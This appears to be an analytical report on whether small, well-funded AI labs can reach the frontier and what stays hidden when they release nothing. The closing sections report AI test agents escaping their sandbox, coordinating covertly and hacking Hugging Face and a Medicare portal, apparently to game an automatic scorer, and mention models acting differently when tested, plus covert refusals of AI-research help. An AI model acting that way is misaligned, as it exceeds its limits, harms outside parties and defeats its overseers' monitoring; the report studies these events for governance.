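Scarcity has some benefits. A company with few chips has a strong reason to look for savings, while a leader might avoid a risky new method because a failed run would be so expensive. DeepSeek, for instance, developed methods that let models keep track of long texts and learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) with fewer computing resources. But it published both methods, so its richer competitors could use them.

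Leaders and followers both need time to copy each other's methods. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less compute. Even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months for a training run, during which the leader would keep improving. To get ahead with a tenth of the compute, a follower would need a method at least ten times as efficient as the leader's and would have to keep it from the leader long enough to use it.

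### Open-weight models and distillation

A new company can start from an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download its weights. The company can then skip the expensive pre-training and spend its money on improving the model.

To estimate how much this shortcut helps, Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months, or eight points on average, since January. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, fits this pattern. It scored 157.3, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed in March.

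The true delay may be longer. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models train more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so four months would be nearly eight. The lag also varies by subject, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

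Distillation from a stronger model is another way to catch up with less compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capability with 3% of its training compute. However, the 3% overstates the savings because it excludes the compute used to train the original model.

DeepSeek's experiments show that smaller models benefit less from distillation. The company used its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored 62.1% after distillation, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

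Distillation requires little text by the standards of AI training. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes training several times as efficient across a broad range of tasks. That would considerably narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it.

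Neither shortcut takes a developer past the leader unless the developer adds something of its own. Open weights arrive months late, and distillation depends on a stronger model, which the leader can keep private or sell only to selected customers. Strong reasoning also seems to require large amounts of reinforcement learning on the new model itself, so the follower still has to pay for chips and build good practice tasks. But the shortcuts let a small company spend less on reproducing old results, and it could use the savings to try a new idea.

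### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a company catching up with less money and fewer chips. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded. High-Flyer used AI for trading and had bought about 10,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips before the United States restricted their export to China in October 2022. DeepSeek could therefore work for some time without outside investors or a popular product.

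Much of the Western press and many investors overlooked DeepSeek until January 2025, when R1 came out and DeepSeek's app became popular. NVIDIA then lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day. DeepSeek had already released coding models in November 2023, described its form of reinforcement learning in February 2024, and released the general-purpose model V2 that May, along with the technique for handling long texts. Chinese competitors noticed sooner, and Alibaba, Baidu and others cut their prices in response to V2's low price. A paper that August described the cluster of 10,000 chips.

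A training cost of about $5.6 million alarmed investors. The figure came from the technical report on V3, which DeepSeek had released in December 2024 and later developed into R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that NVIDIA made for China. It calculated the cost by multiplying the 2.8 million chip-hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The report clearly stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the further training that produced R1. It was a reasonable estimate for one successful run, but many people took it for the cost of building a rival to OpenAI.

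The saving was still large. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024, took 4 × 10^25, though the o1 figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses V3 as a real-world example of how capabilities might advance without more compute.

The table uses Epoch AI's scores to show how DeepSeek compared with the frontier after that. The last column gives the time since the first public model reached DeepSeek's score.

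| DeepSeek model | Score | Best public model at the time | Gap in points | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, May 2024 | 124.6 | 127.6 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 3.0 | 14 months |
| V3, December 2024 | 133.1 | 142.7 (o1) | 9.6 | 3.5 months |
| R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 (o1) | 3.0 | 1 month |
| V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 6.6 | 7.5 months |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | 149.2 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 12.5 | 8.5 months |
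| V4 Flash, July 2026 | 154.4 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 8.1 | 7.5 months |

R1 was the closest DeepSeek came to the frontier. The one-month delay makes it look slightly better than it was, because o1 had just raised the frontier by six points and R1's score fell between the old frontier and o1's score. Reasoning models were also new, and companies that worked out how to train them gained an unusually large amount of efficiency, which DeepSeek did very quickly. Once the other companies had also learned how, differences in compute probably mattered more again.

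By the summer of 2026, DeepSeek was no longer the leading Chinese developer on the index, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max both scored higher. DeepSeek's models have improved greatly since R1, but the company, which came closest to overturning the usual view of compute, has fallen further behind the frontier. Its delay of seven or eight months is still small by the standards of most industries.

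### Challengers that dropped out

DeepSeek became famous because it succeeded, so a fair estimate of a new company's chances must also count the companies that didn't. Inflection AI, founded in 2022 by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and two partners, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. In March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4, by then a year old, with 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's technology. Inflection continued as a much smaller business selling AI services to companies.

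Adept had a similar history. Former researchers from OpenAI and Google founded it in 2022 to build AI that could operate ordinary software, and it raised about $415 million. In June 2024 its chief executive, David Luan, and several colleagues left for Amazon, which also licensed some of Adept's technology. Adept said that continuing to train its own general models would have meant focusing much of its attention on raising money.

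Both companies had experienced founders and more money than almost any earlier AI start-up. But the cost of competing kept rising, and neither had enough revenue to cover it, though neither ran out of cash suddenly. SSI has several times as much money and no product to support, so its money should last longer. Thinking Machines and Discovery Loop may face the same choice sooner if they don't earn enough from customers.

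These cases also suggest that a failed challenger's ideas may end up at a much richer firm. Microsoft and Amazon obtained people and technology without buying either company outright. A small laboratory's promising method could move the same way before the laboratory had enough chips to use it fully.

### The record on public models

The ECI gives the best long record of who has led. Every new high from March 2023 to September 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. GPT-4 led for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and models led for a median of about seven weeks. The top two models in November 2026 were apparently Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

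xAI came closest to breaking in. It was founded in 2023, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 146.9, while OpenAI's o3-pro held the lead with 147.5. The margins of error overlap, so Grok 4 may really have been the better model. People who compare anonymous answers have also rated xAI highly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a ranking from March 2026 that is based on such votes, and xAI was second, just behind Anthropic.

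However, xAI spent heavily to catch up. If Epoch AI's speculative estimates are right, Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. xAI showed that a new company can reach the frontier in about two years if it is willing to outspend the incumbents.

The neolabs have a much shorter track record. Thinking Machines released two models in July 2026, 17 months after the company launched. The better one, Inkling-Small, scored 150.2, which was roughly what GPT-5 had scored 11 months earlier and 12 points below the best public model. That is fast progress for a young company, and the 11-month lag is about what the formula gives for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

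All of this evidence comes from models that outsiders could score. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, so a company that released nothing and reported no results would be absent, however good its model was. The record is therefore strong evidence about companies that compete in public and much weaker evidence about SSI. It is still useful, because a company that was secretly far ahead could have surprised everyone with its first release, and none has in three and a half years.

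A secret lead would also be hard to keep. Suppose a private model had scored 152 in September 2025, when GPT-5 led the public index with 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro would have overtaken it in November, and by the following June the private model would have been more than ten points behind the leader. To stay in front, its developer would have had to keep improving it as fast as companies that spend billions of dollars every quarter improve theirs.

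## Reaching the frontier by a different method or by automated research

A company with a tenth of the leader's compute will stay months behind as long as both use the same methods. It might overtake the leader with a method good enough to outweigh the leader's advantage in compute. It might also use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to do research faster than its staff could alone. Several neolabs are pursuing one of these routes, but none has yet shown the public a frontier model.

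### The argument for a missing idea

Supporters of a new method claim that large language models, the AI behind today's chatbots, lack something that general intelligence requires and that more chips and data won't supply. They add that a small group could discover the missing idea and use it to build a frontier model before richer rivals caught on. People who agree about the flaw in language models often disagree about whether a small group could do this.

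Sutskever gave his version in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn from one task carries over poorly to others. He compares them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, but will probably have a worse career than a gifted student who practised for 100. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and walk so easily, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to explain how people learn them. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning, which a machine could probably copy. He allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make copying it harder.

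He would not say what the better method is. He predicted that current methods would go some distance and then "peter out", and that a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform the models. He put a system able to learn like a person 5 to 20 years away. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling would keep improving models without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. This weaker claim is more plausible, but it is much harder to test because he hasn't said what is missing.

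In the interview, Sutskever said SSI was trying to find out whether some promising ideas were correct. By July 2026, after what Verdict describes as two years on a new line of research, he thought the work deserved a large computer.

LeCun objects more specifically that language models don't plan ahead and that training on digital data alone gives them no way to understand the physical world, according to DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*. AMI Labs wants to build a system that can plan. Its chief executive, Alex LeBrun, predicts that robots with current technology will not be useful in homes or on the street. A reliable household robot controlled by a language model would therefore count strongly against the company's view. But even if LeCun is right about robots, he could be wrong about AGI, because most intellectual work doesn't involve handling objects.

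Mint reports that one of Flapping Airplanes' first interests is training models with less data, and that Spector believes small teams of brilliant young people "actually win". If such a team learns to do this, the billions that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data would give them less of an advantage. The method might save less on chips than on data, since it could need fewer examples but do far more computation on each one.

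Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, takes the argument furthest. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends a version of the old "foom" scenario, in which a small team with very little compute takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. His main premise is that intelligence has an undiscovered "simple(ish) core", and he offers the human brain as proof that one exists. He also argues in Liron and Byrnes (2025), *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom*, that language models will plateau.

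Byrnes guesses that once the new kind of AI showed early signs of general intelligence, researchers would need 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. A company of 50 researchers could do 30 person-years of work in about seven months.

The brain shows that an efficient general learner is physically possible, but not that anyone is close to working out how to build one. Neuroscientists have studied it for well over a century without finding its main algorithm. A simple idea can also take a long time to develop. The basic design of a language model would fit in a short guide, but researchers needed years to turn it into today's chatbots. Byrnes's supporters can fairly reply that computers have only recently become cheap enough to test brain-like methods properly, so the earlier failures count for less.

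### How researchers found earlier advances

Sutskever's best evidence that a small group could find the idea is that earlier advances took relatively little compute. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped build, needed only two graphics chips. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, used no more than 64 in any one experiment, which he thinks would be about two of today's chips. He says the work behind OpenAI's o1 didn't use especially large amounts of compute either. SSI has far more compute than AlexNet or the Transformer needed, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop it from finding a good idea or testing it.

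Recognising a good idea can take a lot of compute. Patel pointed out, and Sutskever agreed, that the Transformer became standard only after researchers had shown that it worked with more and more compute. Because its advantage over older designs grew with scale, a laboratory that ran only small experiments would have badly underrated it. A company with 50 promising ideas and few chips could easily back the wrong one.

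Sutskever replied that SSI's research budget is closer to its rivals' than the funding totals suggest, because the larger companies also have to serve customers, add product features and divide their research among many projects. Patel answered that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. By Sutskever's argument, SSI can afford to test one unusual idea well. But it can't test as many ideas as OpenAI, so it depends more on his judgement about which to pursue.

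The history is also weaker evidence that small companies can reach the frontier than it first appears. AlexNet came from three researchers at a university, but the Transformer came from Google and o1 from OpenAI. A few people with modest resources can make a major advance, but they may well work at a company that can give them thousands of chips as soon as the idea looks promising.

A new method would then have to stay secret long enough to matter. Google's researchers published the Transformer, and anyone could use it. OpenAI kept the details of o1 to itself, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model within months. Sutskever expects rivals to catch up after a future breakthrough too, because a release would show them that "something different is possible" even if they couldn't see how it worked. A company that released nothing wouldn't give rivals that clue, and could probably keep its lead for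 longer than OpenAI did.

Its staff might still take the idea to a richer rival. SSI's co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta after Sutskever refused Meta's offer to buy the company. Mint reports that Thinking Machines had lost three of its founders by January 2026, two to OpenAI and one to Meta. There is no public evidence that any of the four passed on a secret method.

### Whether language models have stalled

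Language models kept improving after Sutskever's November interview, and the best public ECI score rose by more than nine points between then and July 2026. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* concluded that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the leader by then, showed "no immediate walls in training LLMs".

These scores are weaker evidence against Sutskever's later claim that something is missing. He suspects that developers choose practice tasks with the benchmarks in mind, so a model could gain points without getting better at learning. A more direct test is whether a model improves with experience at an unfamiliar task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game repeatedly and kept notes on what they had learned. The models were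 no better after 30 attempts. Most people would improve with that much practice. Newer models may do better.

There is good reason to think that the models of mid-2026 learned poorly from experience. No one knows yet whether fixing this will take a new idea or more work on current methods, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have as much reason as any neolab to look for a fix. The investor Ashu Garg told Mint that he expects the vast majority of neolabs to produce something only "incrementally better", which would not be enough to matter.

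The chance that at least one laboratory succeeds is higher than the chance that any particular one does. If 20 laboratories each had an independent 2% chance of finding a much better method, the chance that at least one would find it would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about a third. But the chances are not independent, because all 20 will fail if no such method is within reach. If one is, several laboratories, including the large ones, may find it at about the same time.

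### How automated research works

Automated research doesn't depend on a single great idea. People give an AI agent a goal, such as training a small model faster, and a budget. The agent then:

1. reads the earlier results and proposes a change;
2. writes the code for an experiment;
3. runs the experiment on the company's chips;
4. measures the result against the best one so far;
5. keeps or drops the change, and uses what happened to choose the next one.

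Many agents can do this at once, day and night, so a company can run far more experiments than its staff could by hand. If the improvements go into the model that powers the agents, the next round of research should be better too. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

Automated research works best when a computer can score the result. For example, AI agents have already beaten human experts at speeding up the training of models about as capable as GPT-2. Deciding which questions are worth asking, or when to abandon a line of research, is much harder to automate.

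Recursive, a start-up led by the AI researchers Richard Socher and Tim Rocktäschel, calls self-improving AI the "fastest path to superintelligence". It plans to automate the whole scientific method, beginning with AI research, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. The company had published no concrete technical results when it announced itself in May 2026.

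Inc. Russia reports that Discovery Loop's staff built their own file storage, version control and scheduling software in the first few months, and that Dean says agents have completed more than 5,000 automated cycles of improvement to models and infrastructure. That number is hard to interpret because Dean has not said how many cycles produced a useful change, how large the gains were or how often a person stepped in. The type of improvement also matters, since a faster file system is a much smaller achievement than a better way to train models. There is no evidence yet that the company's agents can develop a stronger generation of models on their own.

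### An independent test of research agents

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could handle a complete research project. They took questions from two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for chips. The original researchers then graded the results in the role of conference reviewers.

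The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed problems with rented chips and wrote complete papers, though people had to repair a fault in the software that controlled the agents. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The research itself was poor, and the reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other used small experiments to reject six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time arguing that no approach of this kind would work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes on one of the questions,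 although it used up its budget in just over two days.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Several of the lead researchers acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that self-improvement would soon produce runaway superintelligence. They couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its help with AI research, and stronger models have appeared since. Even so, the poor quality of both papers is hard to explain by bias alone.

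If much of AI progress comes from thousands of small, measurable improvements, agents could speed it up a great deal even if they have little judgement and can't write a good conference paper. For now, a small company could plausibly use agents in place of many engineers, but it would still need good researchers to choose the questions.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added people or chips. In their model, this happens if three quantities multiply to more than 1:

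return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Each is estimated to grow threefold a year, so the return is ln(3) ÷ ln(3) = 1. Judging from past models, the response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, with capability measured by the ECI. Each extra ECI point would therefore have to raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

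The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point has been rising.

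Their conclusion depends heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the return to research would be ln(10) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Other corrections make a self-sustaining loop less likely. Staff time is only part of what research needs, so a fourfold gain for engineers means a smaller gain for research overall. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but the margin is too uncertain to be very reassuring.

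### Whether small or large companies gain more

Small companies can rent good agents cheaply. At the budget in Kirgis and colleagues' test, 1,000 six-day projects would cost at most $3 million in model use, or 0.25% of the $1.2 billion that Discovery Loop has raised. The chips for the experiments would cost extra.

However, the companies that own the best models can refuse to rent them out for this purpose. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing frontier language models without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These percentages are small mainly because so few organisations develop frontier models, and the affected organisations could include almost every neolab.

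AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", as Goldman reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Futurism repeats comments by Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, who said that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible but did not remove them. Under the revised rule described in *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 either refuses requests about building highly capable AI or passes them to a weaker model, and notifies the user. A small company can avoid such limits by running an open-weight model on its own chips, but its agents will then be some months behind.

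The shortage of chips is a bigger handicap. Agents can propose far more experiments than a small company can run, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Better methods may also need more compute to be useful. To illustrate this, they describe a deliberately extreme model:

capability = min(algorithmic efficiency, training compute) × training compute

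In this model, once efficiency exceeds compute, further efficiency gains don't raise capability, so it peaks at the square of compute. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute could reach at most a hundredth of the leader's maximum on this scale, however many ideas its agents produced.

The real penalty is surely smaller, and it may partly reflect which methods researchers have looked for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to huge computers because they expected to have such computers. If so, there may be good methods for smaller computers that few people have seriously tried to find. This is one of the better arguments for the neolabs, although nobody has shown that such methods exist.

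Better models also bring large companies more revenue, which pays for the chips to improve those models further. A company without a product has to raise that money from investors. On balance, automated research by itself favours the leaders, who have the chips and the customers and can use their own models before releasing them. A small company's best chance is probably to combine the two routes, with a few good researchers choosing an unusual idea and AI agents doing most of the engineering needed to test it.

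### What outsiders might notice

If Sutskever is right, a new method would attract little attention while SSI tested it on a small scale, but scaling it up would require a large order of chips. SSI's deal with NVIDIA fits this pattern, and outsiders heard about it before SSI had installed the systems. They would have months of warning before a method was scaled up, but would not know what it was or how well it worked.

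Byrnes's scenario would give outsiders almost no warning. *Foom & Doom 1* discusses the implications for governance and testing, because overseers who watch for huge training runs would miss a system that didn't need one. Only the staff, and perhaps an investor or partner who had seen the research, could notice. The scenario is unlikely on present evidence, but chip monitoring would be a poor defence against it.

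Automated research would use many chips, often for thousands of small experiments instead of one large run. A legal threshold for a single run could miss much of this activity, and a company's headcount would become a poor guide to how much research it was doing. The most useful evidence would be in the company's internal records. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish, including how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. If that last share rose sharply at a company with no public model, a regulator would have good reason to ask what the company's agents had built.

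## What stays hidden when a developer releases nothing, and why it matters

When a company orders thousands of chips, outsiders can infer that it plans to train a large model, but not what the model will be able to do. They normally learn this after release. If the developer never releases the model, it can keep the model's abilities private unless staff or investors disclose them or the developer reveals them by mistake.

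### One model from training to internal use

A hypothetical company has 50 staff, several billion dollars and no product. It trains a model, tests it and uses it for its own research. The table shows what outsiders could learn at each step if the company volunteered nothing and no law required it to report.

| Step | A regulator | A rival | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering chips and collecting data | The size of the order, if the supplier or an investor announces it | The same, plus hints from hiring and from data suppliers | News of the funding round |
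| Pre-training | That a data centre is using a lot of power | A rough estimate of the training compute | Almost nothing |
| Post-training | Almost nothing | Hints from people who change jobs | Nothing |
| Testing | Nothing | Perhaps a rumour from an investor | Nothing |
| Internal use | Nothing, unless an employee comes forward or something goes wrong | Perhaps a rumour that research has sped up | Nothing, unless something goes wrong |

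Outsiders know most about a project before it has a model, and they know less as the model becomes more capable. Electricity use doesn't show how good the model is, because a data centre uses about as much to train a bad model as a good one. Rivals may know more than regulators, because they hire from the same small group of researchers as the developer.

Some information stays private even when a company releases a model. Bengio and colleagues report that developers usually limit what they reveal about training data. This matters for safety because researchers have shown that removing certain material from the data can stop a model from learning about biological threats. Outsiders who haven't seen the data can't check whether the developer removed that material.

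A model in internal use is also harder to assess than a product. Customers want a stable version, so a company that sells its model has to settle on one. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer can continuously retrain an internal model and connect it to other systems, with no obvious moment to stop and reassess it. The results of a safety test in March might therefore not apply to the model in use in June.

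### How capability could rise unseen

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that companies could make their internal models much stronger without anyone outside knowing. His argument concerns inference, which means running a trained model. A model that computes for longer before answering usually does better on hard problems. Ord offers a rule of thumb:

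effective training compute ≈ actual training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

If a company trained a model with 10^24 FLOP and then gave it 10,000 times as much inference compute, the model would perform like one trained with 10^24 × 10,000^0.7 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The rule has limits, because many methods stop helping beyond a certain amount of inference compute.

A company could also use the extra computation to train a better model:

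1. It lets the current model work on each problem for a long time.
2. It trains a new model to give the resulting answers directly, without the long computation.
3. It lets the new model work for a long time on harder problems, and repeats the process.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. It started with only the rules and played 25,000 games against itself in each round. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A 40-day run produced an even stronger version.

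No step in this process requires a release. Each round could also take much less time than a new pre-training run, so a model might improve several times between visible chip orders. A company without customers could use all its chips for this process.

Ord acknowledges that the comparison with Go is limited, because Go has a clear winner and much intellectual work has no such test. He accepts that the process might stall early or succeed only in subjects such as mathematics and programming. He also wrote when pre-training seemed to be reaching its limits. That now looks too pessimistic, since Bengio and colleagues found a year later that more compute for initial training was still improving models. But his point about secrecy still holds, because a company could combine both methods in private. He also thought that European law would not apply to such a model until the company deployed it,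 although Kwon and Casper read the law more broadly.

### Harm before release

An unreleased model can still cause harm if someone steals it or if it acts outside the limits its developer set.

Theft is a danger because a trained model is a set of files that a thief can copy. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive. Training also creates many copies, since developers spread the weights across many chips and save intermediate versions. The developer may have needed tens of thousands of chips to train the model, but a thief could run it on a few. Ord thinks stolen weights would be worth less if a model needed a lot of inference compute to perform well. That would deter a criminal gang more than a hostile government, which could afford the chips. If the developer had kept the model secret, other governments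 wouldn't know there was anything to look for.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that models can act outside their limits during testing or internal use. In the larger one, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability by giving AI agents a set of security problems called ExploitGym and switching off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The agents had no direct internet access, but they got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

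The agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype that was mainly responsible for the break-in. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the prototype. The agents had turned an OpenAI file-sharing system into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on it, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. An internal team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert about it on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

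The other incident involved a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it hacked into the portal, where it read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

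| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Main event | 8–13 July, with a peak from 11 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Victim discovers the breach | In the week of 13 July, by itself | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI discovers its role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI informs the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of the breach | 16 July | 24 September |
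| Public learns that OpenAI's agents did it | 21 July | 24 September |

The Medicare case took 14 weeks to become public. For eight of those weeks OpenAI apparently didn't know about it, and for another four it knew but hadn't told the Australian government. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

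### If the developer had been little known

If a secretive company with 50 staff had run the same tests, Hugging Face would still have detected the break-in, since it did so without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly described an attack that an AI agent system carried out from start to finish.

Identifying the culprit would have been much harder. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that Hugging Face did not know which language model the agents were using, or whether it was hosted or open-weight. Many people would probably have blamed criminals. Investigators might eventually have traced the agents through the accounts they had used on four outside services, but OpenAI's own investigation made the connection within a week of the attack. A small company might not have had the monitoring tools to make that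 connection. If it had found out, it would have had to choose between admitting an embarrassing and possibly illegal act and hoping that nobody traced it.

Without OpenAI's disclosure, the Medicare breach would probably have stayed secret. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's systems had not detected it, so the only evidence anyone had noticed was in OpenAI's records. OpenAI reviewed billions of agent runs in those records because of the Hugging Face breach. If Hugging Face had missed the breach of its own systems, Australia might never have heard about the one at Medicare.

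A small company would also be less likely to cause an incident on this scale, because it could not run as many agents for as long. Both incidents happened at one of the world's best-known AI companies, so they are not evidence that secretive developers are more careless. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have admitted their models also hacked real systems during testing. These companies looked for such incidents and reported them. If less visible developers report none, that would be only weak evidence that they have had none.

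### The loss of outside testing

Good test results can mislead even a secretive developer that tests its own model conscientiously. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models that developers had tuned to sound warm and friendly. These models made mistakes, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, yet scored about the same on benchmarks. Other experiments have found models that do worse in tests than elsewhere, or that behave differently when they recognise a test. A company with 50 employees and no customers may never notice faults like these.

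Outsiders can also correct a developer's explanation of what went wrong. In July, OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to ExploitGym. The research groups METR and Redwood Research then studied about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and written. They concluded instead that the agents could already produce an answer to any problem, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. OpenAI's first account suggested that better protection for the answers would help, but if METR and Redwood are right, it would not have addressed the agents' main reason for breaking in.

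OpenAI didn't have to publish the prototype for this review to happen. A company with no product could give independent testers the same kind of access in confidence, but it would still control what they saw. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report omitted the instructions it had given the agents.

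### Governments with little time to respond

Public models give governments some warning. Officials can try each new one, and voters who use it may start to support rules that seemed extreme a year earlier. If companies keep their best models to themselves, Ord expects policymakers to underestimate the technology, pass fewer rules and then face a sudden shock when a company deploys a much stronger system. They also wouldn't know whether AGI was getting closer, so they couldn't judge whether they needed emergency measures.

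Governments struggle to keep up even with public models, because major laws usually take years and the best models improve from month to month. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials may choose bad rules if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for good evidence. A hidden model makes the dilemma worse, because officials who wait get no new evidence about it.

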